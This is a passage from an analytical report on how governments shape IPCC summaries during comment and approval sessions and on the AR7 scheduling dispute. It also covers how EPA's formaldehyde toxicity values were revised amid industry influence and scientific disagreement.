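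Some of the other checks do help. Governments were no more likely to comment on passages written by their compatriots, which makes it less likely that they had arranged for friendly authors. Governments nominate candidates, but the IPCC's own leadership chooses among them, and it selected 721 of 2,858 for this round of reports. Shared nationality made no difference for purely editorial comments. That rules out a general fondness for one's own government, but it is equally consistent with favouritism on substantive comments and with those comments being better.

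Crippa and Bayer invited 1,201 current and former IPCC authors to an anonymous survey about their motives, and 225 replied. About 60 percent said they had become authors partly for visibility in their field, 26 percent cited future appointments, and 27 percent cited the prospect of shaping research funding. Two-thirds thought IPCC reports affect national research priorities. Nearly half had felt a conflict between the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. These answers show that the rewards exist. But the questions were about why people become authors, and a wish for visibility doesn't show that anyone accepted a weak comment. Some respondents insisted that authors judge comments on their merits. Another wrote that authors "might fear retaliation", which would be pressure in the ordinary sense.

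The survey also included an experiment in which authors saw six invented draft statements, each with a government comment, and said whether they would change the text. One comment proposed calling human influence the "primary" rather than the "dominant" driver of warming. Another asked to remove "must" from a sentence on cutting fossil fuel emissions. The survey software randomly attributed each comment to the author's own country or another one. This deals with the expertise problem because the comment's quality is the same whichever country it is attributed to.

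The 167 authors who took part accepted about 54 percent of the comments from other countries and about 5 percentage points fewer from their own, a difference that could easily be chance. Crippa and Bayer had preregistered the prediction that shared nationality would make authors more likely to accept a comment. They say they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they found, but the margin of error still makes a gain of 10 points or more unlikely. Among the 19 participants who were not researchers, comments from their own country did significantly worse, by 18 or 19 points, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

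Crippa and Bayer reconcile the two results by noting that real authors decide in teams, so no one person answers for a decision, and can justify it from a report of more than 1,000 pages. A participant deciding alone has neither protection and may avoid looking partisan. This explanation is reasonable, though they admit they arrived at it after seeing the results. A survey answer also carries no prospect of a grant. But only the experiment holds the quality of comments constant, and the favouritism disappears there, as it would if better comments had produced it.

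### The draft as a yardstick

Crippa and Bayer treat the scientists' draft as an approximation of the state of the science and count movement away from it as political influence. The American comment shows that this method can count an improvement as influence. The scientists had written that wind and solar have a lower share of electricity than of capacity because of their lower capacity factors, meaning that they run at full output for less of the time. After the comment, they explained that the same installed capacity produces about twice as much electricity from wind as from solar. The new sentence is more useful and no less accurate, but the data count the change as a success for the US government.

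Scientists may also write a draft cautiously before any government has commented on it. For the IPCC's 2013 report, scientists wrote about the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the report, draws on interviews with the chapter's authors. They had learned from comments on earlier drafts, and from rumours, that some governments disliked the emphasis on cumulative emissions, and they prepared for resistance as they wrote. They seem to have responded by making the text easier to defend. Another team might drop a finding it expected to lose, and a comparison of the draft with the final text would then show no influence. Governments also approve the outline of each report before the writing starts.

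Counting every change as political overstates government influence, while comparing the summary with a draft that already allows for objections understates it. No one has measured either error. The full report would be a better baseline, because governments do not negotiate its chapters line by line. Several authors told Crippa and Bayer after the survey that they judge comments by whether the chapters support the change. For example, Hai reports that during work on the most recent round of reports, China asked to replace a reference to phasing out fossil fuels with weaker wording, and India and Saudi Arabia wanted the reference removed. Whether the weaker wording misstated the science depends on what the chapters had concluded.

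Crippa and Bayer's assistants recorded whether the text had changed, not whether it had become less accurate. Specialists could check the accuracy of every edit by comparing the old and new sentences with the chapters they cite, without knowing which version came first or which government had asked for the change.

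## What happens in the meetings where governments approve summaries

A government whose written comment is rejected can raise the point again at the approval meeting. The IPCC schedules about five days for this meeting, and any government present can delay approval of any sentence. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, reconstructs these sessions from observation and interviews with chairs, authors and delegates. *Governmental Approval* draws on its author's attendance at IPCC plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for UN environmental meetings, publishes accounts of who said what, and a few scientists have written about their experience of these meetings.

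### From the projected text to approval

Governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The scientists who co-chair the working group behind the report weigh when to release the draft, because delegations that get it early have time to prepare stronger objections, while a late release means the meeting begins with complaints.

Staff project the text on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. Its authors sit on the podium beside the chair, explain what they changed in response to the written comments, and point to the evidence in the full report. Delegates raise their country's flag to speak. Some ask what a term means and others want different wording, and the chair keeps pressing them for specific proposals. The authors then say whether each proposal fits the underlying chapters. The opening sentences can take hours, because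 delegates can comment on an introduction without technical knowledge.

When delegates can't agree, the chair sends the passage to a contact group, a side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Smaller disputes go to a huddle, sometimes in a corridor. Here the authors work on the wording directly with the objectors. They may leave the room to redraft or consult the rest of their chapter team, while delegates phone a minister or send home a photograph of the proposed sentence. The result goes back to the full meeting, where a government that missed the side meeting can raise the objection again. The chair declares a sentence approved when nobody asks to speak.

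If there is still no agreement, IPCC rules allow the summary to record the disagreement in a footnote. Governments dislike being named there and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. They can also agree to delete the disputed passage.

In principle every government has a veto, but it needs enough delegates to use it. Hughes examined the sessions that approved five of the IPCC's synthesis reports, which combine the findings of each round. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate, who could attend only one contact group at a time. In the Bulletin's accounts of the three main approvals of 2021 and 2022, the EU and its members made 24 percent of the interventions, India 15 percent, Saudi Arabia 11 percent and the United States 9 percent. Some interested parties barely appear in such counts because, as Hughes points out, other countries with large fossil-fuel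 interests can leave the objecting to Saudi Arabia and preserve their own goodwill.

### What the authors can refuse

The IPCC would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without its authors' consent, so in practice the authors can reject a sentence that the full report does not support. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) contains several examples from the approval of the latest synthesis report. Iran wanted a mention of natural causes of warming, and an author objected that their contribution was minimal. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" rating, the chair reminded delegates that the authors decide the ratings. Mexico wanted a list of regions that suffer disproportionate losses to say "Latin America" instead of "Central and South America", which excluded Mexico. The authors said the literature did not support the change, and Mexico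 settled for a footnote about the southern part of the country.

The authors have no similar power to keep a supported sentence in the summary. Every government present must agree to it, and a government can object without showing that it is false. At the same meeting, 15 countries backed a French proposal to add a figure tracing the chain from emissions to warming. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and a small-group discussion failed to produce agreement. The figure stayed out of the summary, although it was already in the longer report.

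Authors can threaten to resign or to go public. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, says governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When the authors threatened to leave, the delegates became more cooperative, and they reached agreement the next day.

Publicity can restrain governments too. At the 1995 approval of the IPCC's summary on climate science, the Saudi delegation missed the small-group meeting on a disputed passage and then objected to the resulting text. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. Mohammad Al-Sabban, who led the delegation, replied that Santer's job was to serve governments and not to have an independent opinion. Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

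### The country groups of 2014

In April 2014 governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. They were also negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, which would replace the arrangements of the Kyoto Protocol. Under Kyoto, developed countries had taken the lead in cutting emissions, and fast-growing economies were grouped with the poorest countries. Figures in the draft summary instead grouped countries' emissions by income, which would separate the fast-growing economies from the poorest countries.

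The dispute had already appeared in the written comments. One commenter objected to a statement that developed countries bear much of the responsibility for climate change, arguing that developing countries had produced 48 percent of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft stressed the decade after 2000 and neglected both the longer record and emissions per person. Most of this argument was about which years and groups the summary should emphasize for negotiators, since the emissions data allowed either choice.

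A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. Governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. According to the Bulletin, as quoted by Hughes, the countries opposed to income groups were concerned that policymakers would draw on the summary in negotiating the new agreement. They objected to how others would use a finding, which this report counts as pressure. Governments also cut text on international cooperation, after a dispute partly over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked.

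Robert Stavins, an economist who had drafted the section on cooperation, complained to the IPCC's leadership that government representatives in small closed groups had suppressed text that might weaken their negotiating positions. Other authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and some suggested that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. David Victor and two colleagues wanted more prominence for the full chapters and the technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

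Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, also writing in *Science* that year, called country grouping perhaps the most contentious issue of all, because it was linked to national commitments under the new agreement. If so, the report's country groups already had implications for who should pay, and a government could object to them without disputing any measurement. In 2015 Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's leadership, still defended approval sessions in general for creating broadly shared ownership of the science.

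The income groups were open to fair criticism, but that doesn't justify deleting them. Governments could have printed emissions by income group beside emissions by the Kyoto categories for comparison. Instead, they withheld accurate information because of how it might be used.

The episode also supports one of the economists' predictions, though it is a single case. The summary was not binding, but its wording mattered more to governments while they were dividing up commitments, and they fought hardest over the material most relevant to that division.

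### Fossil fuels and finance in March 2023

The synthesis report that governments approved in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 condensed the reports of the previous eight years. Much of its text came word for word from summaries that governments had already approved, so delegates could argue mainly about which agreed findings to repeat and how to qualify them.

Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted to add that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors instead offered a sentence saying that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones, and the meeting approved it. The approved sentence is much weaker than the proposed one, because "many" became "some", "is" became "may", and it doesn't name fossil fuels.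 But the three countries had asked for an addition, so the draft lost nothing. Elsewhere in the summary, the authors accepted new wording on the large contribution of solar and wind power to cutting emissions.

Another draft sentence said that existing and planned fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit more carbon dioxide than the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming allows. Saudi Arabia asked for the qualification "without additional abatement", and the authors agreed. The qualification is accurate, because a power station that captures its carbon emits less, but Germany thought it seemed to prescribe a policy. By Hughes's count, Saudi Arabia had tried seven times to add the word "unabated" during the 2022 approval of the report on cutting emissions. Each insertion is defensible on its own, but together they make continuing to use fossil fuels with carbon capture seem like the normal alternative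 to using less of them.

Germany and Norway later wanted more about the limits of carbon capture. The authors offered one sentence from the 2022 summary, but Saudi Arabia insisted that any addition also include the benefits, and the entire 2022 paragraph went into a footnote. In a dispute about removing carbon dioxide from the air, the Saudi delegate said that if the text mentioned barriers to removal, her country would require similar language on the feasibility of solar power and other renewables. This was bargaining, because the difficulties of solar power are not evidence about carbon removal. The authors left the barriers out of that paragraph, saying that a later one covered them.

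When the subject was money, countries that might have to pay raised doubts about definitions and evidence, as oil exporters have a reputation for doing. India, with support from Saudi Arabia and Brazil, asked for a reference to the $100 billion that developed countries had promised to developing ones by 2020. The meeting approved a sentence saying that the flows in 2018 fell short of the goal. Switzerland and the United States then wanted to delete a sentence on gaps in climate finance, arguing that neither "climate finance" nor "developing countries" had an agreed definition. Saudi Arabia replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands also tried to remove a chart of investment needs from the longer report, because governments had not approved it in 2022. China and Mexico defended the chart, which stayed, and the United States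 put its opposition on record.

Governments argued mostly about which numbers to include and how prominent to make them, and rarely challenged the size of an estimate. The draft gave emissions since 1990, but India, supported by China, Saudi Arabia and others, wanted the earlier period as well. The authors confirmed that both figures were accurate, so the summary attributes 58 percent of historical carbon dioxide emissions to the years before 1990 and 42 percent to the years since. China also obtained a clause saying that emissions had grown more slowly in the 2010s than in the previous decade. When Tanzania, China, India and Saudi Arabia objected to a paragraph full of figures on how fast emissions must fall, the figures were moved to a table directly below it.

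The meeting ended 49 hours late. By the final day no African delegates remained, and when Brazil's delegate left there was nobody from South America. Those still in the room informally agreed to make no further changes unless necessary, out of fairness to those who had gone. The authors were tired too. When China asked why "countries" had become "regions" in a sentence on developing countries, an author answered that nobody could remember, and they changed it back.

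### A report without a summary

Governments also approve the summary of the UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook, a broad assessment of the state of the planet, through a similar process. In October 2025 they failed to agree on a summary for the seventh edition. The authors would not change their findings, and the report appeared without a summary.

In 2014 the IPCC's authors got an approved summary with material missing, while the Outlook kept all its findings but lost its official summary. That loss matters because few officials read a full assessment. IPCC authors told Hughes that mostly reviewers, colleagues and students read entire chapters. A government that wanted the Outlook's findings out of official circulation therefore got part of what it wanted without changing the report. But authors on future panels can now point to a case where scientists refused to cut their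 findings and still published, which makes a threat to do the same more believable.

### Shared ownership or weaker findings

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments cannot easily disown a text they have accepted. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Negotiators generally expect nobody to reopen an approved statement in the climate talks, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy. According to *Governmental Approval*, most government comments also make the text clearer, and some provide a useful check on abstract claims.

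Critics object to the caveats and cuts that consensus requires. Governments can also approve a summary without fully supporting it. The United States approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming but put a statement in the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. A few weeks later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference.

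The best-documented losses from government approval are omissions and extra qualifications, few of which made the remaining text false. These losses are small for a reader who also consults the chapters, but much larger for a minister who reads only the summary. Whether approval is worthwhile despite them depends on how much less governments would use a summary they had not approved, and nobody has measured that.

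Observers can record who objected, what the authors answered and how the sentence changed, but they are less able to record why. But the Bulletin does not name countries when it describes contact groups and huddles, where delegates settle many of the hardest disputes. Interviewees also have a stake, because authors and co-chairs tend to count a text that passes unchanged as a success. Authors who had a paragraph cut have more reason to publish an account than those whose text passed without dispute.

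Governments now disagree about how to record the meetings. In Bangkok, Germany, Belgium and France complained that the IPCC's official session reports did not name speakers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Saudi Arabia opposed counting how many countries had taken each side, saying that every member's view has equal weight. India considered the numbers irrelevant in a body that works by consensus, though it would accept full transcripts. The governments put off approving the reports of three earlier sessions.

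### The date of the next reports

A government can also reduce a report's influence by delaying it until after the decision it was meant to inform. Since January 2024, governments have failed six times in a row to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's next three main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They settled the schedule with little difficulty in the two previous rounds, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*. Many delegates at the October 2025 session worried that governments were micromanaging the IPCC's scientific leadership.

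The dispute is about the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The review ends at the 2028 climate conference and is supposed to inform the next round of national climate targets. At a session in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, delegates narrowed the possible schedules to four, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

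| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Only the physical science report would arrive before then under any of the options. Options 1 and 4 would still deliver all three reports before ministers conclude the stocktake at the end of the year.

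European countries, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments want all three IPCC working group reports in 2028. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors took a similar view in an open letter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. They promised to keep working and argued that an assessment cannot inform decisions made before it is published.

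Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). They say that a compressed timetable would overload reviewers and governments, and that the IPCC should not fit its science to a political calendar. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends. Publishing later would also allow more time for research from poorer countries.

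The worry about poorer countries is well founded. In the IPCC's last two rounds, 14 countries supplied 60 percent of the authors who drafted the summaries, and the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34 percent. In an older IPCC survey, about a third of the developing and transition countries that replied had not carried out a government review of any of the reports covered, compared with an eighth of developed countries. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, and Hughes suspects that the true share is higher.

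The countries with the fewest resources generally do not want the IPCC to delay its reports. The Least Developed Countries group expressed disappointment at the outcome in Addis Ababa and warned that reports on adaptation, finance and climate damage would be less useful to the stocktake if they came later. Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and protect participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which could raise the cost of completing the reports by up to a quarter. They did not adopt the idea because they agreed on neither the schedule nor the budget.

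The major oil exporters among the countries asking for 2029 would benefit if the report on cutting emissions missed the stocktake, so pressure is a plausible but unproven explanation. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, Saudi Arabia and India were among those who insisted on discussing the timetable, which the chair, Jim Skea, had left off the agenda because he saw no sign of flexibility. India blamed the deadlock on the IPCC's leadership. A fair test of the stated reasons would be whether the countries asking for delay accepted an earlier date if they got the extra delegates, time between reviews and support they say poorer countries need.

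In Addis Ababa the delay again hurt small delegations most, and some had to leave for their flights before the talks ended. Skea suspended the session on 16 October, after an impasse of nearly three years (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). The IPCC secretariat has asked delegates to keep 1 to 3 December 2026 free for an online continuation limited to the work plan and the budget. Meeting online saves the cost of flights, but Senegal complained in 2023 that poor connections had severely limited several African delegations during an earlier online approval.

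## The record of disputes over EPA toxicity values

Unlike an IPCC summary, which obliges nobody to act, an EPA toxicity value can cost a manufacturer money every year. Companies have disputed some of these values for decades. The disputes are well documented because EPA publishes drafts and reviewers' reports, and opponents sue the agency or request its internal papers.

The longest dispute concerns formaldehyde, a gas used in wood glues, plastics, paints and sealants. The United States makes or imports 1 to 5 billion pounds of it a year. In its 2020 screening of outdoor air, EPA estimated that formaldehyde poses a greater cancer risk than any other toxic air pollutant.

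### Thirty-five years to replace one number

IRIS published its first cancer value for formaldehyde in 1989, a unit risk of 0.000013 per microgram per cubic metre, which EPA had calculated from nasal tumours in rats. In 2010 EPA issued a draft replacement that relied on studies of exposed workers and counted leukaemia as well as cancer of the upper throat. The new unit risk was several times higher.

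EPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its draft formaldehyde assessment. Their 2011 report identified "recurring methodologic problems", according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*. The reviewers accepted the link to throat cancer but thought EPA had not made its case on leukaemia. EPA began revising the assessment in 2014. Although the industry welcomed the criticism, it was review rather than pressure, because it came from outside scientists who published their reasons.

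The next delay is harder to defend because officials could withhold a draft without making a scientific argument that outsiders could check. EPA's scientists had finished a new draft before President Trump first took office in 2017, according to The Scientist's *EPA Stalls Release of Carcinogen Report*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The draft linked formaldehyde to leukaemia and to cancers of the nose and mouth. Officials neither published it nor sent it to the Academies. ProPublica connects the delay with a Trump appointee who had worked for Koch Industries, whose subsidiary made formaldehyde.

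EPA released the draft in April 2022, under the next administration, and the Academies appointed another panel. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, demanded that the Academies restart the nominations and remove any members or staff with actual or apparent conflicts of interest. It also sued over the panel in 2023, but the review continued. The panel concluded that EPA had used accepted methods, although it could not fully reproduce the agency's handling of one 1984 study. Its chair noted that the members had not carried out their own assessment or proposed other values.

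EPA published its final formaldehyde assessment in August 2024. The assessment was 926 pages long and took 35 years, according to the California Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA’s Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*. The new unit risk, 0.000011, was slightly below the 1989 figure and covered only throat cancer, although EPA had concluded that formaldehyde also causes leukaemia. The assessment also gave formaldehyde its first IRIS reference concentration, 7 micrograms per cubic metre.

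After all that time, the cancer value had hardly changed. For manufacturers, however, the relevant comparison is with the 2010 draft, whose higher value never took effect. The Academies' criticism explains part of that outcome. The documents aren't enough to determine how much the delay contributed, because an assessment finished in 2017 might have reached the same value.

### The evaluation of January 2025

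An IRIS value has no legal force until another part of EPA uses it. For formaldehyde, this happened mainly under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Once EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, the Act requires the agency to propose a rule within a year and finish it within two.

EPA's chemicals office issued a draft evaluation in March 2024 that used the IRIS values, which were also still in draft. Two advisory committees reviewed parts of the work. They were the Human Studies Review Board, which judges experiments on people, and the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, which reviews evaluations under the Act. The chemicals committee met for four days in May 2024 and largely advised against using the IRIS values. EPA used them anyway in the final evaluation, published on 3 January 2025.

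EPA now says that from January 2021 to January 2025 its leaders directed the chemicals office to rely on the IRIS work. The evaluation therefore also reflected a decision by senior officials to favor the IRIS scientists and the Academies' panel over the chemicals committee.

EPA found that 50 of 51 workplace uses and 8 of 12 consumer uses contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk, but it excluded outdoor air. ProPublica calculated that 320 million Americans live where the lifetime cancer risk from outdoor formaldehyde is at least ten times the level EPA aims for. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* explains that the agency's model of outdoor air made extremely cautious assumptions and that the cancer estimate was uncertain.

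### What the December 2025 memorandum changes

Eleven months later, under new leaders, the chemicals office proposed three main changes to its risk calculation in *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025). EPA would stop using the IRIS reference concentration and unit risk. It would judge inhalation of any duration by a value for short exposures. It would also recalculate that value, lowering the point of departure from 0.5 to 0.3 parts per million and the uncertainty factor for differences between people from 3 to 1.

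The lower point of departure looks stricter, but the smaller factor more than offsets it:

- January 2025: 0.5 ppm ÷ 3 = 0.167 ppm
- December 2025: 0.3 ppm ÷ 1 = 0.3 ppm

The short-term level that EPA treats as safe therefore rises by 80 percent. The Attorneys General of New York, California and other states (2026) complained that readers who see only the lower point of departure could mistake a looser standard for a tighter one.

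EPA divides the point of departure by the estimated exposure to get a margin. It finds a risk if the margin is smaller than the uncertainty factor. The exposures below are the point of departure divided by EPA's published margins for workers.

| Use | Exposure estimate | Exposure (ppm) | Old margin (3 needed) | New margin (1 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn and garden products | High | 0.17 | 2.95 | 1.77 |
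| Oxidising and reducing agents | High | 0.23 | 2.18 | 1.31 |
| Recycling | Typical | 0.22 | 2.31 | 1.38 |
| Recycling | High | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The first three estimates failed the old test but pass the new one. Lawn and garden products had missed the old cutoff by less than 2 percent, so almost any change in method would have let them pass. The economic models predict the most pressure on estimates this close to the cutoff.

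EPA also lists laboratory chemicals and a group of adhesives and sealants as uses for which at least one worker estimate now passes. The margins for those two uses don't fall by the 40 percent that the arithmetic requires, so either the exposure estimates changed or EPA misprinted some figures. All five uses still contribute to the unreasonable risk because workers also get formaldehyde on their skin, and EPA says its overall finding stands. The practical effect would come later, in the rule, which the states expect to allow higher workplace concentrations.

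EPA would no longer have a separate limit for long exposures, so its new value of 0.3 ppm would apply to them too. One ppm of formaldehyde is about 1.23 milligrams per cubic metre, so 0.3 ppm is about 370 micrograms, more than 50 times the IRIS reference concentration of 7 micrograms. It is also about 40 times the 9 micrograms or so that the IRIS unit risk gives for an accepted cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. By the same unit risk, a person who breathed 0.3 ppm for a lifetime would have an extra cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000, which EPA's new method would put at zero.

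These ratios overstate the change in what most workers would breathe. A factory that keeps every 15-minute peak below 0.3 ppm will usually have a much lower average. To meet the IRIS reference concentration, though, its average would have to be about a fiftieth of that limit. In a new house, where furniture and wood panels give off the gas steadily, the average can be close to the peak, so a short-term limit offers less protection.

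### EPA's scientific case

EPA argues that formaldehyde causes cancer only at concentrations high enough to kill cells. The gas reacts with the first tissue it touches, in the eyes, nose and throat, and little of it travels further. High concentrations kill cells in the lining of the nose. The lining grows back, and repeated regrowth over a long enough period can lead to tumours.

Irritation begins at lower concentrations than cell damage. Rats' nasal cells multiplied faster at about 2 ppm but not at about 1 ppm, according to a World Health Organization review that EPA quotes. Volunteers in sealed chambers noticed irritation below 1 ppm. EPA concludes that a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer. It applies one value to both 15-minute and lifetime exposures because, it says, irritation depends more on the concentration in the air than on the length of exposure.

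The revised point of departure comes from four such volunteer studies. EPA had chosen 0.5 ppm because people exposed to a steady 0.5 ppm in a 1987 experiment showed no effect. But in a 2013 experiment, sensitive volunteers reported more irritation at 0.3 ppm with brief peaks of 0.6 ppm. Without an uncertainty factor, 0.5 ppm would have left these people unprotected, so EPA lowered the point of departure to 0.3 ppm.

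The agency can also cite its advisers. The chemicals committee wrote that the IRIS unit risk "should not be used by OPPT for risk assessment". OPPT is the office that evaluates chemicals under the Act. The committee said most of the information presented at its meeting supported a threshold below which there is no cancer risk. It criticised the studies behind the reference concentration for relying on questionnaires and failing to rule out other causes. To account for differences between people, it suggested a factor of 1 or 3, and the human studies board thought no factor was necessary when the effect was irritation.

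EPA therefore chose a factor that its advisers had endorsed, and the choice is defensible. The January 2025 factor of 3 was also within the chemicals committee's range. For short exposures, the 80 percent increase comes largely from switching between two options that outside scientists had offered.

### The replies from California and other critics

The proposal to drop the cancer calculation has much less support. OEHHA (2026), the California office that assesses health hazards, argues that formaldehyde also damages DNA directly. If it does, some risk remains at concentrations too low to kill cells. IRIS concluded that direct DNA damage and repeated cell regrowth both contribute to cancers of the nose and throat, and the Academies' 2023 panel supported that conclusion. EPA's 2005 guidelines call for a straight-line estimate, with no safe threshold, when a chemical acts directly on DNA or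 when the way it causes cancer is uncertain.

The dispute is about what happens at low concentrations. Cell death may well explain most of the tumours in heavily exposed rats, but that wouldn't show that direct DNA damage is harmless to people who breathe much less. Members of EPA's chemicals advisory committee also disagreed. Many thought the cell-death mechanism predominated, while a minority accepted that DNA damage contributes to throat cancer.

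OEHHA also disputes that irritation is the first harm to appear. IRIS found reduced lung function, asthma and allergies at lower concentrations than EPA's new point of departure. EPA counters that studies of people in their homes can't easily separate the effects of formaldehyde from those of dust mites, mould and traffic pollution. It also cites European reviews that found the evidence on childhood asthma unconvincing. This is a reasonable objection to the IRIS reference concentration, although the Academies' panel had reviewed the assessment without rejecting it.

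EPA's treatment of sensitive people is weaker. The 2013 experiment tested 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40, and the researchers identified the sensitive ones by their reaction to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. The WHO used two of the same volunteer studies but applied a factor of 5, and set its indoor air guideline at about 0.08 ppm. EPA quotes the same WHO review to support a threshold and to discuss children's sensitivity, but does not adopt the factor.

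One of EPA's own tables is also evidence against the memorandum. EPA states that none of the volunteer studies found effects at a steady 0.5 ppm or below. Yet its table of results shows that, in the 1983 experiment, volunteers who felt nothing for the first two hours at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm reported discomfort in the next three hours. This discomfort is an effect below the proposed point of departure, and it suggests that the length of exposure matters, at least over several hours.

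Kristina Thayer, OEHHA's director, previously led EPA's IRIS programme, so her office has an interest in defending the programme's work. But anyone can check the office's objections against the published studies.

The other states add legal objections. EPA's regulations allow it to revise a finished evaluation only if it restarts the process or if the revision protects health or the environment, and the states argue that a looser limit would protect neither. They also rely on IRIS. New York, for example, starts from IRIS values when it sets guidelines for air and water, and Washington State's rules name IRIS as the preferred source for cleaning up contaminated land.

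EPA declined to seek another scientific review. EPA (2025) says the memorandum carries out recommendations peer reviewers had already made. This is true of the factor of 1 and the use of irritation. The claim is less convincing for the decision to set aside the cancer value, where the chemicals committee was divided and the Academies' panel had supported IRIS.

### Conflicts of interest on the chemicals committee

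The Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment at the University of California, San Francisco, a research group that campaigns for stricter chemical rules, alleges that several of the scientists whose advice EPA cites had ties to industry. Its *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians* (2026) name six members of the committee.

The ties vary in strength. One member worked as a toxicologist for Ashland, a company that buys and uses formaldehyde. Another had been president of an institute that chemical companies founded and largely funded, and had promoted its model of formaldehyde and cancer. A third worked for Ramboll, the consultancy that supplied Denka's alternative value for chloroprene, and had published research on formaldehyde with money from a manufacturer. One objection to a fourth is membership of a scientific society that has a pesticide company among its sponsors,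 a much weaker link.

In its comments, UCSF PRHE claims that the Ramboll scientist received money from FormaCare, the association of European formaldehyde producers, but the claim is weakened because the 2008 paper cited as evidence is not hers. That paper reports one of the four volunteer experiments behind EPA's value, so producers did pay for part of the evidence, although the WHO relied on the same experiment for its stricter guideline.

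None of this proves that a committee member misjudged the science. A company toxicologist may know the literature on formaldehyde better than most academics. But when one party employs or funds several members of a panel, outsiders can infer less from the panel's majority view. The American Chemistry Council had made much the same complaint about the Academies' panel, so each side has objected to the membership of the committee that disagreed with it.

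### The documents released in 2026

UCSF PRHE's *EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) finds that the memorandum matches industry positions on the main points, including the threshold for cancer and the removal of the IRIS values. The match doesn't show how EPA reached its decision. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, later obtained EPA and industry documents through a freedom of information request.

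Perkins (2026) described these papers for the Guardian in *Trump EPA relied on industry science to weaken formaldehyde cancer rules*. In February 2023 EPA held a three-day meeting with formaldehyde producers, users and trade groups. Rory Conolly, whose industry-funded studies support a safe level of exposure, was one of the presenters. Soon afterwards an official of the American Chemistry Council emailed EPA to argue that 0.3 ppm was safe. In 2024 EPA rejected Conolly's work because it contained "model uncertainties that were too large to use in risk assessments", but the next year it proposed 0.3 ppm.

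Two former officials of the American Chemistry Council, Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, now help lead EPA's chemicals office. In 2022, while still at the trade group, Dekleva wrote to EPA that IRIS "implied" 0.3 ppm was safe. A former EPA scientist told Perkins that both women directed the change and approved its final wording. Senator Merkley's office (2026) wrote to EPA to ask what it had done to prevent undue influence after appointing four former industry lobbyists to senior posts in the chemicals office.

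EPA told Perkins that the previous administration had used flawed analyses and that the new assessment considered a wider range of views. Conolly called EPA's position consistent with his research but wondered "how they got there". He also said EPA had not properly considered a 2023 update to his work, and that industry funding alone was no reason to dismiss a study.

The passages that EPA quotes, and OEHHA's description of a minority view, show that more members of the chemicals committee leaned towards a threshold than towards the view that any exposure raises the risk of cancer. Perkins reports the latter as the committee's finding, and his account needs correcting on this point.

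The European Union also adopted 0.3 ppm, in 2019, as its limit for an eight-hour working day. The match between EPA's figure and the American Chemistry Council's is therefore weak evidence that EPA copied the trade group's number. European practice does less to explain why EPA applied a workplace figure to everyone, at home as well as at work.

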